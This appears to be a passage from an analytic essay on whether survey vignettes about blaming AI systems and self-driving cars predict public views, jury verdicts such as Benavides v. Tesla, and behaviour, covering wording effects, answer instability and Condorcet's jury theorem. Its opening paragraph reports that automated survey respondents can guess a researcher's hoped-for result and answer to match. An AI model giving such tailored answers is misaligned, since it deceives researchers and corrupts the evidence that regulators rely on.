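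Random assignment doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a fifth of the respondents are machines. If the machines rate humans and robots the same, a true gap of 10 points will look like 8, and the researcher will only underestimate it. But Westwood also found that the automated respondent could work out what a researcher was hoping to find and give answers to match. If the machines produce a gap of 30 points and the real people show none, the study will report a gap of 6 points, which in a large sample would look like a successful replication.

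Replications of the mine dilemma and the Moral Machine are especially exposed to this problem, because the original papers have been online for years and a model may have learned their results in training. A model given the same story could then reproduce the published answer without being told to. Studies from 2015 or 2021 are much less affected, so in this respect their data are more trustworthy than those from a new replication.

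A regulator who commissions a new study should therefore ask how the researchers know that their respondents are real people. Recruiting by post from a list of home addresses helps, though someone who joins honestly can still have a chatbot answer the questions. In-person interviews are safer, and the NOAA panel preferred them long before these problems arose. They also cost far more, so the regulator may only be able to afford a few hundred respondents instead of a few thousand. A few hundred is enough to detect a large difference in blame but not to measure a small one.

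## How wording, answer options and repetition change the answers

A finding can replicate and still depend on how the question is worded, because teams that reuse the same wording also reproduce its effects. Suppose 60% of people support software that "stops drivers from causing crashes", but only 40% support the same software when it is described as something that "takes control away from drivers". An official who chooses between these descriptions partly determines how much support the survey finds, perhaps without noticing.

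People may reasonably answer differently when a new version of the question adds a relevant fact or a better option, so not every change in their answers is a framing effect. Researchers often disagree about whether a particular change to a question should have affected the answers, as they did in an exchange in Nature about the Moral Machine.

### Letting people choose equal treatment

In their main study, Bigman and Gray asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should behave. About half had to choose between two programs, such as one that kills elderly people to save children and one that does the reverse. The others could also choose to treat the two groups equally. Each of the eight questions was about one feature of the victims or the situation.

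When participants had two options, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results, although the task was simpler and the sample much closer to the general population. When equal treatment was added as a third option, it was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. The contrast was sharpest for sex, where 87.7% saved women when they had to choose, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. For age, about 80% chose equal treatment.

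These answers are consistent. Someone can think a car should ignore sex and still lean slightly towards saving women when that option is missing. A slight leaning is enough to decide a forced choice, so a large majority can consist of people who barely care. "Nearly nine in ten would save women" would accurately describe the two-option answers, but it would mislead a legislature that could forbid cars to consider sex. Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine that the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but they wouldn't have shown that people want cars to consider race.

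In their reply, Awad and colleagues objected that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third, which made equal treatment sound better. They suggested that the third option could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Neither team tested that wording on respondents.

However, Bigman and Gray had also tested a less flattering version of the third option on 843 Americans. It said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted the car to spare law-abiding people over lawbreakers. Awad and colleagues point out that on half the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the main study. The wording may not explain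 the whole drop, because these respondents came from Mechanical Turk, while the main study used samples roughly matched to the two countries' populations. Even if support for ignoring age fell by the full 27 points, a narrow majority would still favour it.

In Bigman and Gray's last study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on the situation, such as how many people were in danger. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, sex and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9%. This is close to the question a regulator has to answer, but it grouped several personal features together, so respondents could not choose a car that favoured children but not executives.

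Awad and colleagues argue that Moral Machine users who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it in their own choices. If millions had done so, the results would have shown no preference for the young. That is true, but few people would think to express a view about age this way.

Better evidence comes from the Moral Machine's sliders, whose midpoint meant equal treatment and had no label to make it sound good or bad. Equal treatment was the most common position for sex, fitness and status, but users leaned clearly towards saving more lives, the young and people crossing legally. However, the sliders started at positions based on users' earlier choices, and people may not have moved them far from there. The pattern was similar among users who had moved the slider in question, but they may also have stopped too close to where it started.

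The most common answers under each method were:

| Feature | Forced choice | Slider | Equal treatment offered in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Save more | Save more | Save more |
| Age | Save the young | Save the young | Treat equally |
| Obeying the law | Save the law-abiding | Save the law-abiding | Depends on the wording |
| Social status | Save higher status | Treat equally | Treat equally |
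| Sex | Save women | Treat equally | Treat equally |
| Fitness | Save the fit | Treat equally | Treat equally |

Bigman and Gray are right that forced choices can't show whether people want self-driving cars to discriminate, and the Moral Machine's own slider responses support them on sex, fitness and status. Awad and colleagues are right that wording affects how many people choose equal treatment. The slider responses also suggest that the preference for saving the young isn't just the result of leaving out an equal-treatment option.

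The question of age therefore remains unsettled, and a larger sample wouldn't settle it. Awad and colleagues allow that the two methods may be measuring different parts of preferences that are still fragmented and inconsistent. If so, there is no true percentage for regulators to discover. They can at least insist that the survey offer every option open to them, including a ban on considering age.

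### From two options to four

A dilemma can leave out other options besides equal treatment. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added two options to each of 307 two-option dilemmas, some based on film plots and others on conflicts that an AI system might face. One added option was a compromise that kept something from both sides, and the other changed the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in a person the dilemma had left out. When people could choose among all four options, one of the added ones was the most popular answer in about 61% of the dilemmas.

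This effect is smaller than it sounds, because two of the four options were additions and people choosing at random would have picked one about half the time. Only 31 people took part, and five judged each dilemma, so one person could easily change the most popular answer. Separate groups saw the two-option and four-option versions, so the experiment can't show how many individuals would have changed their minds. It made little difference whether people or an AI model had written the additions (60% and 62%).

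Choi and colleagues also cite a much larger experiment by Guzmán and colleagues (2022), in which 1,745 people judged dilemmas about war. When intermediate options were available, 71% chose a compromise at least once. This is better evidence that two-option surveys miss a view many people hold. Surveys about blame have a similar problem when they leave out a party respondents would have blamed.

### How the vignette describes the machine

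Researchers also have to decide whether to write that a robot "knew" what would happen or only report what it did. The seven experiments in *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) compared good and bad consequences of an action by a human or a robot. When the text described the robot in mental terms, people held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. After the researchers removed the mental language and clarified the question about responsibility, people instead gave more praise for good consequences than blame for bad ones, and they also thought the good consequences were more intentional.

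The reversal occurred for humans as well as robots. The researchers suggest that people assume the best about an agent unless they are told of a guilty state of mind. But the researchers changed the description and the question together, so the reversal doesn't show how much either change mattered.

Mental language may also be a relevant detail. On Malle's account of blame, observers should ask what an agent knew and intended. "The robot knew" therefore gives respondents a relevant fact, though the parties in a real case would probably dispute it, as they would the robocar's decision not to override Hank.

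Hobbies are a clearer case of irrelevant detail. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* presented some respondents with Tay, an AI system that gave high-status people priority for COVID-19 vaccines at a university. The description presented Tay as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee, had a dog and loved Star Wars. Other respondents read about an AI system with no such description. The 163 participants judged this case, a similar one about news censorship, or both. They rated the humanlike AI about two-thirds of a point more at fault than the other AI on a seven-point scale.

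Even here the texts differed in another way. In one, Tay "determined" the order of vaccination, while in the other the program "was used to determine" it, which suggests that a person was using it. That suggestion could explain part of the extra blame.

In Joo's next experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some also read that it was named Tony, was fun-loving, played the guitar and could make intentional decisions. They assigned the AI 0.35 standard deviations more responsibility than the other participants did, and the company 0.34 less. Joo used one-sided tests, and neither result would have been statistically significant in the usual two-sided test.

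The answer format may explain why the company's share of responsibility fell. In this experiment respondents had to divide 100% of the responsibility among the parties, so a larger share for Tony meant a smaller share for somebody else. In the vaccine and censorship experiment respondents rated each party separately, and the company's rating did not fall significantly. The 100% format is defensible because juries that divide fault must also reach 100%, but a lower percentage for the company doesn't necessarily mean that people think it behaved better.

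Joo's findings fit earlier work on robots. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* cites a study in which people blamed a humanlike robot more than a machinelike one for failing at a task. This makes the direction of Joo's effect plausible, but its size is still uncertain.

Changing a single noun can change people's answers. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) gave each of 397 people one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model", and asked what they associated with it. In a second study, 622 people read a short case in which a manager or a machine assigned maintenance work or evaluated an employee's phone calls. The researchers changed only the name of the decision-maker. The term affected how complex people thought a system was and how much they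 trusted it.

Langer and colleagues didn't measure blame, so their studies can't show whether people blame an "algorithm" less than an "AI". But their findings are a reason to be careful when comparing the blame studies, which variously described a repair robot, an AI program and a robocar. Some of the disagreement among those studies could come from the different terms. Inconsistent terms are also a problem for lawmakers. Langer and colleagues note that the EU's data protection law uses the term "automated means", while its ethics guidelines refer to algorithms, AI systems and robots.

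### Asking the same people again

Most surveys ask each person once, so nobody learns whether the person would have given the same answer a few days later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by repeatedly asking people who should receive a kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, and in each session they chose between the patients in 60 invented pairs. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how many people depended on them. Six pairs appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features so that participants would be less likely to recognise the repeated pairs.

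The two studies began with 30 and 82 people, but many dropped out, and the results come from 19 and 52. Stability was the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer, so someone who picked Patient A eight times out of ten was 80% stable.

Participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the pairs with an obvious answer. On the controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues report that people departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18% of the time. In the larger study, the averages for the three controversial pairs were between 12% and 14%. Individuals ranged from perfect consistency to an even split, and only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

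These figures make people look more consistent than a simple retest would. If someone chooses Patient A 86% of the time and a researcher asks them twice, their two answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the larger study, participants were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that were unusual for them. For one controversial pair, these took 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for their usual answers. Participants changed their answers most often when their other choices suggested they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. Some may have been indifferent, which would make switching reasonable, but who got the kidney would still matter to the patients.

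Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each participant's choices. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. People seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. But this comparison understates how consistent people are a little, because each same-person model used choices from one session, while the between-person models used all sessions and so were less noisy.

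A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), gave similar results among 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when some features favoured one patient and some favoured the other. Some people came to rely more heavily on the one feature they cared about most, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. The growing reliance on one feature could reflect fatigue or a clearer view of what matters, and the choices alone can't show which. The people who kept returning may also have been more conscientious than those who dropped out, in which case the true rate of change is higher.

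### When individual changes affect the average

A survey's overall result can be stable even when individual respondents change their answers. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people lean towards Patient A and 300 towards Patient B, and each gives their usual answer 86% of the time. The expected vote for A is 700 × 0.86 + 300 × 0.14, or 644. If people waver independently of one another, their changes mostly cancel out and the total usually stays within about 20 votes of 644, so A wins every time. But the survey understates A's lead, because more people switch from A to B than from B to A.

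Averaging works less well when the public is almost evenly split. For one pair of patients in Boerstler and colleagues' study, 52 participants chose Patient A 52.9% of the time, with an average stability of 86.4%. If they answered once more, changes in their individual answers alone would give Patient B the majority about a quarter of the time. With 5,200 such people, this would almost never happen. Even then, a regulator might not want to base a rule on such a small majority.

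A larger sample doesn't correct the error when people change their answers in the same direction. If a televised crash turns one respondent in ten against self-driving cars, support falls by 10 points whether the survey has 100 respondents or a million. Slanted wording also pushes everyone who reads it the same way, so a framing effect can distort a survey even when its margin of error is small.

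Averaging many people's answers doesn't improve a personal decision aid. If a doctor wants software that reflects the doctor's own priorities, other people's answers can't correct for the doctor's changes of mind.

### Telling robust results from fragile ones

The effects above vary a great deal in size:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Adding an equal-treatment option | The leading answer changed on most of Bigman and Gray's questions |
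| Making that option sound less attractive | Support fell by 16 to 27 points on half of them |
| Giving an AI a name and hobbies | About a third of a standard deviation more responsibility, in one small experiment |
| Asking again, with features and positions shuffled | Under 1% departed from their usual answer in clear cases, 12 to 14% in controversial ones |

The last row also gives some idea of the effect of order. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled each pair, so the changes they measured include any caused by the order of the features or the patients' positions. Order made almost no difference when the answer was clear. It may have contributed to the changes in the controversial cases, but the data don't show how much. Order could matter more for judgments about other subjects or judgments that follow a different dilemma.

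A regulator could test whether a survey result is robust by having people on opposite sides of the issue each write a version of the question, which the other side must accept as accurate. Every version would include all the options the regulator could actually adopt. Randomly chosen groups would answer different versions, and some respondents would answer again a week or two later. The regulator could treat a majority as robust if its margin above 50% is larger than the biggest shift between versions or occasions, with some allowance for sampling error. Otherwise, the regulator should regard the question as open.

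Bigman and Gray's results show how this rule would work, though they are an imperfect test because nobody agreed on the wording beforehand. Support for ignoring sex passes easily, since it was almost 48 points above half in the main study and the largest drop on any question after the rewording was 27 points. The majority for sparing law-abiding people fails, since it was only three points above half and appeared only after the rewording. Support for ignoring age narrowly passes on wording, but answers on the sliders favoured the opposite view, so a regulator shouldn't claim public backing for either policy on age.

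The same rule applies to differences in blame. Suppose replacing a driver with software lowers blame by 10 points, but calling the software "Tony" raises it by 12. The regulator shouldn't rely on the 10-point drop, even if the study has been replicated several times with the original name. The finding that people blame the driver more when both driver and car fail is better supported, since it has held up in different vignettes. None of those studies set out to test the wording, but a regulator could do so cheaply by replacing "the robocar decides not to override him" with "the software does not intervene".

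## Do hypothetical judgments predict verdicts and behaviour?

Even if the majority view stays the same however a question is worded, it may not match what people do in a real case. This matters to anyone who uses survey answers as a forecast, such as a carmaker predicting how juries will divide fault or a city predicting whether passengers will board a driverless bus. One warning sign is that people who approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others were reluctant to buy them. The most direct tests come from outside AI, and the results of the two best known seem to conflict.

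### A button and six mice

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) brought students into a laboratory one at a time and showed them an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send the current to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

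One or two weeks earlier, the 192 students who faced this choice had rated ten written dilemmas, most of them about killing one person to save several. Another 83 students rated the same dilemmas but only read about the mice and said what they would do.

In the group that read about the mice, 34% of students said they would let the five be shocked, compared with 16% who did so in the laboratory. A forecast based on the written version would therefore have predicted about twice the actual rate of inaction, though it would have correctly predicted that most students would press the button.

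The written dilemmas were worse at predicting individuals' choices. In the hypothetical version, each extra point of approval for sacrificing one person (on a five-point scale) multiplied the odds of choosing the button by 2.14. In the laboratory, it multiplied them by 1.35, an effect that could easily be due to chance. Approval did predict fewer doubts and less discomfort among the students. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for actual behaviour.

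The data do not support a conclusion that strong. Judging by the reported statistics, the 95% confidence interval around 1.35 runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, so the result is compatible both with no link and with a link as strong as the one found on paper. The critics Evans and Brandt tested whether the strength of the link differed between the two groups and found no significant difference. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, conceded that the study was too small for that test, but maintained that the laboratory group was large enough to reveal a link of the size found on paper.

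It's also unclear how real the choice felt. On average, students said afterwards that they had been 55% sure no shock would come. Most were still very uncomfortable, and accounting for their scepticism didn't change the results, but the experiment tested how people act when they doubt the shock is real.

### Shocks to people and small sums of money

Bostyn's team later replaced the mice with people. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies in which 794 participants could let two volunteers receive a real, painful shock or direct it to a third. Bostyn explains in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* that to choose the third volunteer, participants had to walk up, look the person in the eyes and press a button on their shoulder. This time, answers to written dilemmas did predict behaviour. The paper calls the link moderate, while Bostyn's essay calls it "only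 very modest".

Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Bostyn adds that people's first choices did not help predict their second. Both statements can be true if one option drew about 80% of the choices each time, because two unrelated choices would then differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Written dilemmas usually leave out earlier events, but here those events changed many people's decisions.

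Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, tested the link over a longer period. He recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley problems four to five years earlier. They had to choose whether to let a trolley destroy other participants' $1 bonuses or divert it to a side track, where it would destroy a different number of bonuses. People who had consistently minimised deaths in the earlier survey were more likely to minimise losses in this one. Those who had let the larger group die were somewhat more likely to let the larger number of bonuses be destroyed. The evidence that earlier answers predicted later choices was weaker for people who had pulled the lever when it did no good. The stakes were small, but it is striking that answers about imaginary deaths predicted choices about bonuses years later.

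*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, calls the evidence on whether hypothetical judgments predict behaviour "rather mixed". It attributes this partly to studies that measure both the judgment and the behaviour only once. A single answer and a single act are both noisy measures of a person, so the correlation between judgment and behaviour will look weaker than it is.

How well hypothetical judgments predict behaviour also seems to depend on what the real choice involves. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, pointed to their own earlier experiments with real stakes, whose results partly differed from those of the mouse study. In one, participants' decisions affected how many charity meals went to children. Bostyn and Roets suspect that taking away a benefit feels different from inflicting pain. If so, a survey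 could predict how people act in one of these situations but not in the other.

### Votes on Swiss citizenship

The most encouraging test comes from Switzerland, where many municipalities held referendums from 1970 to 2003 on whether individual immigrants could become citizens. Voters received a short official description of each applicant. According to MIT News, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 40% less likely to succeed than otherwise similar applicants.

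Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, showed invented applicants to a representative sample of the same population. The descriptions used the same features as the official ones, so the researchers could compare each feature's effect in the survey with its effect in the referendums. Of the several survey designs they tested, the most accurate was a conjoint experiment that showed two applicants side by side. Its estimates were on average within 2 percentage points of the referendum effects.

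The Belgian study, by Bostyn and colleagues, tested whether a student's answers predicted that student's act. The Swiss study, by Hainmueller and colleagues, tested whether a feature such as country of origin moved the average survey answer as much as it moved the average vote. Individual inconsistency can make predictions about each person fail while mostly cancelling out in averages.

The tasks also differed in how much the survey left out. A Swiss voter read a few facts about a stranger and marked a ballot, so the real decision was already almost a vignette. The students in the laboratory had live animals in front of them and a timer running. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* gives a further reason to expect the difference, since it reports that people's stated intentions tend to match their behaviour better when they have little at risk. The Swiss voters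 had nothing at risk when they voted on someone else's citizenship.

A juror, like the Swiss voter, judges strangers from a description and has no personal stake in the outcome. Someone deciding whether to ride in a driverless car is more like the student with the button. Vignettes should therefore predict how jurors lean better than they predict what passengers will do. But jurors also hear days of testimony, argue with one another and often have to set damages, none of which was part of the Swiss votes.

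### Agreement about outrage, disagreement about money

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, studied how jurors turn moral judgments into dollars. They described personal injury cases to people eligible for jury service and collected judgments of how outrageous the defendant's conduct was, how severely to punish it and how much to award in punitive damages. Punitive damages are money a defendant pays as punishment, on top of compensating the victim.

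In *Assessing Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade report that people largely agreed when they rated outrage and punishment on a scale from 0 to 6, and that the ratings were much the same across race, age, education, wealth and gender. The dollar awards varied greatly, and they remained erratic when the researchers combined the answers of randomly chosen groups into "synthetic juries".

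Jurors can agree about a company's conduct but disagree about damages because they have no clear way to convert outrage into dollars. Suppose two jurors both rate the conduct 5 out of 6, but one thinks a 5 deserves $500,000 and the other thinks it deserves $50 million. They might still rank ten companies in the same order. Their disagreement is hidden on the rating scale but appears in dollar awards, which have no upper limit. The awards weren't random, however, since they rose considerably with the harm to the victim and the size of the defendant.

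Exxon paid for the survey while it was contesting a $5 billion punitive award over the Alaska spill. Its interest in showing that juries are erratic is a good reason to look for other evidence, and real courts provide some. *Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Hastie, Payne and colleagues, 2002) describes two identical cases against BMW, argued before the same judge in Alabama. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other nothing.

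In the experiment with roughly 500 mock juries, Kahneman and colleagues found that discussion raised large awards and lowered small ones, which made juries even less predictable than the individuals in them. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson's review of the 2002 book, lists the increase in both the size and the variability of awards after discussion among the main findings of some twenty experiments.

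A good survey might predict which of two companies a jury would consider worse. It might also predict shares of fault reasonably well, since percentages stop at 100. It has little chance of predicting the size of a punitive award, because even a second jury hearing the same case might award a very different amount.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known verdict on shared control so far includes both a percentage of fault and punitive damages. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. While he bent down to pick up his phone, the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

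On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation came to $42.6 million, which implies a total of about $129 million. The jury also ordered the company to pay $200 million in punitive damages. *Benavides v. Tesla*, by WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, calls the verdict the first in America to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot.

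The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and records a brief filed on 9 July urging the court to throw out the verdict. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief the same day, asking the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that means three times Tesla's share of the compensation, the $200 million punitive award would fall to about $128 million.

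The jury's division of fault fits the studies of shared control, in which respondents blamed the driver more than the car when both had failed. The amount Tesla was ordered to pay is harder to reconcile with those studies. Awad and Levine expected juries to be biased towards absolving carmakers, but this jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame and ordered it to pay nearly twice the victims' entire compensation.

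The two halves of the verdict are psychologically compatible, because someone could reasonably think that the driver, McGee, caused most of the harm and that Tesla deserved severe punishment for its part. A percentage of fault compares the parties with each other, so a very careless driver lowers the company's share however badly the company behaved. A punitive award depends on how outrageous the company's own conduct was. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) treats the two halves as inconsistent, arguing that a $200 million punishment has no basis when the jury held the driver mainly responsible.

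The blame vignettes did not measure how much people would make a defendant pay. Kahneman and colleagues' experiments are a better guide to that, although they did not involve AI. They suggest that the award will be large when the defendant is a huge company and the victim has died. In his later essay, *Outrage heuristic*, Sunstein argues that ordinary people punish according to their outrage and reject much of the economic reasoning about what punishment is for. A carmaker that used the blame studies to estimate its costs would have been roughly right about who would be blamed more, but would have badly misjudged the damages.

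### What the jurors knew

The jurors also had a good deal of information that no vignette about Hank and the robocar included:

| | Hank and the robocar | Benavides v. Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | Saw the pedestrian and stayed in his lane | Bent down for his phone |
| The software | "Decided" not to override him | Did not prevent the crash |
| The company | Absent from the story | Its internal evidence and marketing were central |
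| The setting | One person answering online | A trial, then deliberation |

Before the trial, Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* described some of the marketing at issue, including a 2016 Tesla video that said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage. The article suggested that such claims might make a jury more willing to blame a product's designers than its users. Electrek, an electric-car news site, thinks the verdict matters because jurors could compare Tesla's claims about Autopilot with what the system did.

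Marketing matters under the path model of blame. If a company tells drivers that the car is driving itself, jurors may expect less of the driver and more of the company. A vignette that leaves out the marketing might therefore predict a larger share of blame for the driver than a jury would assign. The 33% figure isn't enough to confirm this, because nobody knows what the same jurors would have decided without the marketing evidence.

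Even the part of the verdict that fits the shared-control studies is little evidence that they predict verdicts. A driver who looks for his phone at 62 miles per hour is obviously careless, and he would get the larger share of the blame under almost any theory. Suppose the driver would get the larger share in 90% of cases like this one if the studies predict verdicts, and in 80% if they don't. Someone who was 50% confident that the studies predict verdicts should then be only 53% confident after seeing this verdict.

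By contrast, two California juries found in Tesla's favour in 2023 in cases about crashes involving Autopilot. Those outcomes look more like the leniency that Awad and Levine predicted, but the facts, evidence and state law were different, so the three verdicts are not enough to establish a trend.

### The cases that never reach a jury

Most such lawsuits settle before trial. Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, who died in a 2018 crash, just before their trial was due to begin in 2024. In September 2025, weeks after the Miami verdict, it settled two more suits over crashes in California. The timing suggests that the verdict made trials look riskier to Tesla, though companies settle for many reasons and usually keep the terms confidential.

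Settlements affect which cases reach a verdict, as well as how many. If both sides expect a jury to award about $10 million, they can save legal costs by settling for about that much. They are more likely to go to trial when they expect very different results. Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case* reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement in Benavides, about a quarter of what the jury ordered it to pay. Trials therefore contain an unusually large share of cases that experienced lawyers found hard to predict. A survey could predict those verdicts poorly even if it would have done well on the cases that settled.

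The bias can also make a survey seem more accurate than it is. A company that knows it has embarrassing internal documents may settle to keep them from a jury. The remaining trials would then involve companies that look relatively good, and the verdicts would tend to match a survey that predicted leniency.

### Judgments about machines people had not used

The age of the data is another problem. Most of the founding studies collected answers between about 2015 and 2021, when respondents had to imagine a capable AI system, but many people now use one every day.

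Old answers can still be useful. The Swiss referendums ended in 2003, and a survey about a decade later still reproduced the effects of applicants' features. Dickinson found traces of people's old choices after four to five years. But in both studies people were judging other people, and beliefs about what humans can do changed little in the meantime, whereas beliefs about what machines can do have changed a great deal.

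Repeated surveys show that general attitudes to AI can change quickly, and that people don't simply grow more comfortable with it as it becomes familiar. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. The motoring organisation AAA found that 55% of American drivers were afraid of self-driving cars in 2022, 68% in 2023 and 61% in 2025.

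These surveys measure worry, and someone can fear a machine without blaming it for a particular accident. There seems to be no equivalent series that puts the same question about blame to comparable samples every year or two. The closest is the decade of work by Malle's group on the mine dilemma, but its first studies were small, so any difference between their results and later ones could be due to chance rather than a change in attitudes.

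Experience with automated cars could plausibly make people assign more blame or less. A driver who has used one for a year knows how hard it is to stay alert while supervising it, and may excuse another driver who didn't. But the same driver also knows that the car makes mistakes, and may blame others more because they should have known it too. As systems improve, people may also expect more of the software and blame it more when it fails.

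The average can shift even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose people who have used automated cars give the driver 50% of the blame, and people who haven't give 65%. The average is then 62% when a fifth of the public has used one and 56% when three-fifths have. Researchers could detect this by recording respondents' experience, but they would also need to follow the same people over time, because people who choose to use automated cars may have judged drivers differently to begin with.

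Until someone has done that, a regulator should retest even a general pattern from that period before relying on it. The retest would be cheap because Awad and Levine's materials already exist. A representative sample could answer the original vignettes alongside versions that describe a current system.

### Registering predictions before the verdict

A better test would compare survey forecasts with verdicts that haven't happened yet. Researchers would choose lawsuits heading for trial and write a vignette for each one from public court documents, and lawyers for both sides would check that it was fair. Residents eligible for jury service in the same district would then answer the questions on the jury's verdict form, such as each party's percentage of fault and whether to award punitive damages. The researchers would publish a dated forecast before the trial began, so that they couldn't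 reinterpret the survey results afterwards to fit the verdict.

Randomly assigning respondents to different versions of the vignette could help explain any errors. Some would read only about the crash, while others would also read about the company's marketing or its internal documents. If only the responses to the longer version matched the verdicts, short vignettes would be the problem. If neither group's responses matched, the researchers could look at a third group that discussed the case before answering.

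Such a study would need more than a handful of trials. If surveys correctly identified the party with the larger share of fault 80% of the time, a study of 20 verdicts would have an 80% chance of showing that they did better than a coin toss, which would take at least 15 correct forecasts. Doing better than a coin toss is also too low a standard. If juries put most of the fault on the driver in 16 of the 20 cases, someone who always guessed "the driver" would be right 16 times without a survey. To be worth paying for, the survey would have to predict the percentages of fault that juries assign more accurately than a simple rule, or than experienced trial lawyers.

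Twenty trials about automated cars could take many years to accumulate. Researchers could start with ordinary product-liability cases, which are far more common, and add AI cases as they arise. Mock jurors have begun to judge invented cases about generative AI, and the same materials could be adapted to real ones. If a registered case settled, the parties might agree to disclose the amount in confidence so that researchers could still score the forecast against it.

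## When does wide agreement count as evidence about right and wrong?

Even if a survey correctly predicted all twenty verdicts, respondents and jurors could be making the same mistake. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the best-known argument that majorities get things right.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a group that decides by majority vote between two options, such as "guilty" and "innocent". He assumed that:

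- one option is correct, whatever the group decides;
- each member picks the correct option with the same probability, which is above one half;
- the members' chances of being right are independent, so learning that one member is right makes it no more likely that another is.

Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows. For an odd number n of people who are each right with probability p:

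P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of people who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. If each person is right with probability 0.55, the majority in a group of 11 is right 63% of the time. This rises to 84% for a group of 101 and 99.9% for a group of 1,001.

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each of 1,001 people independently has a 45% chance of being right, the majority will be right less than one time in a thousand. In criminal cases, DNA evidence may later reveal how often jurors were wrong. Nobody has a comparable check on judgments about what a character in a vignette deserves, so nobody can measure how likely each respondent is to be right.

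Philosophers also disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), argue that the theorem doesn't require moral facts independent of human beings. A standard that a society constructed would do, as long as it existed before the vote. They think ambiguous questions are often the bigger problem in politics. Blame surveys can have this problem too, since respondents who mean different things by "blame" are answering different questions.

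### A shared error

Survey respondents never meet, but slanted wording can still give them all the same error.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a vignette's wording is misleading. Each respondent is right with probability 0.61 if the wording is fair and 0.41 if it is misleading. The average is 0.7 × 0.61 + 0.3 × 0.41 = 0.55, so a single respondent is exactly as reliable as before. A large group is not:

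| Respondents | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 11 | 63% | 62% |
| 101 | 84% | 70% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 70% |

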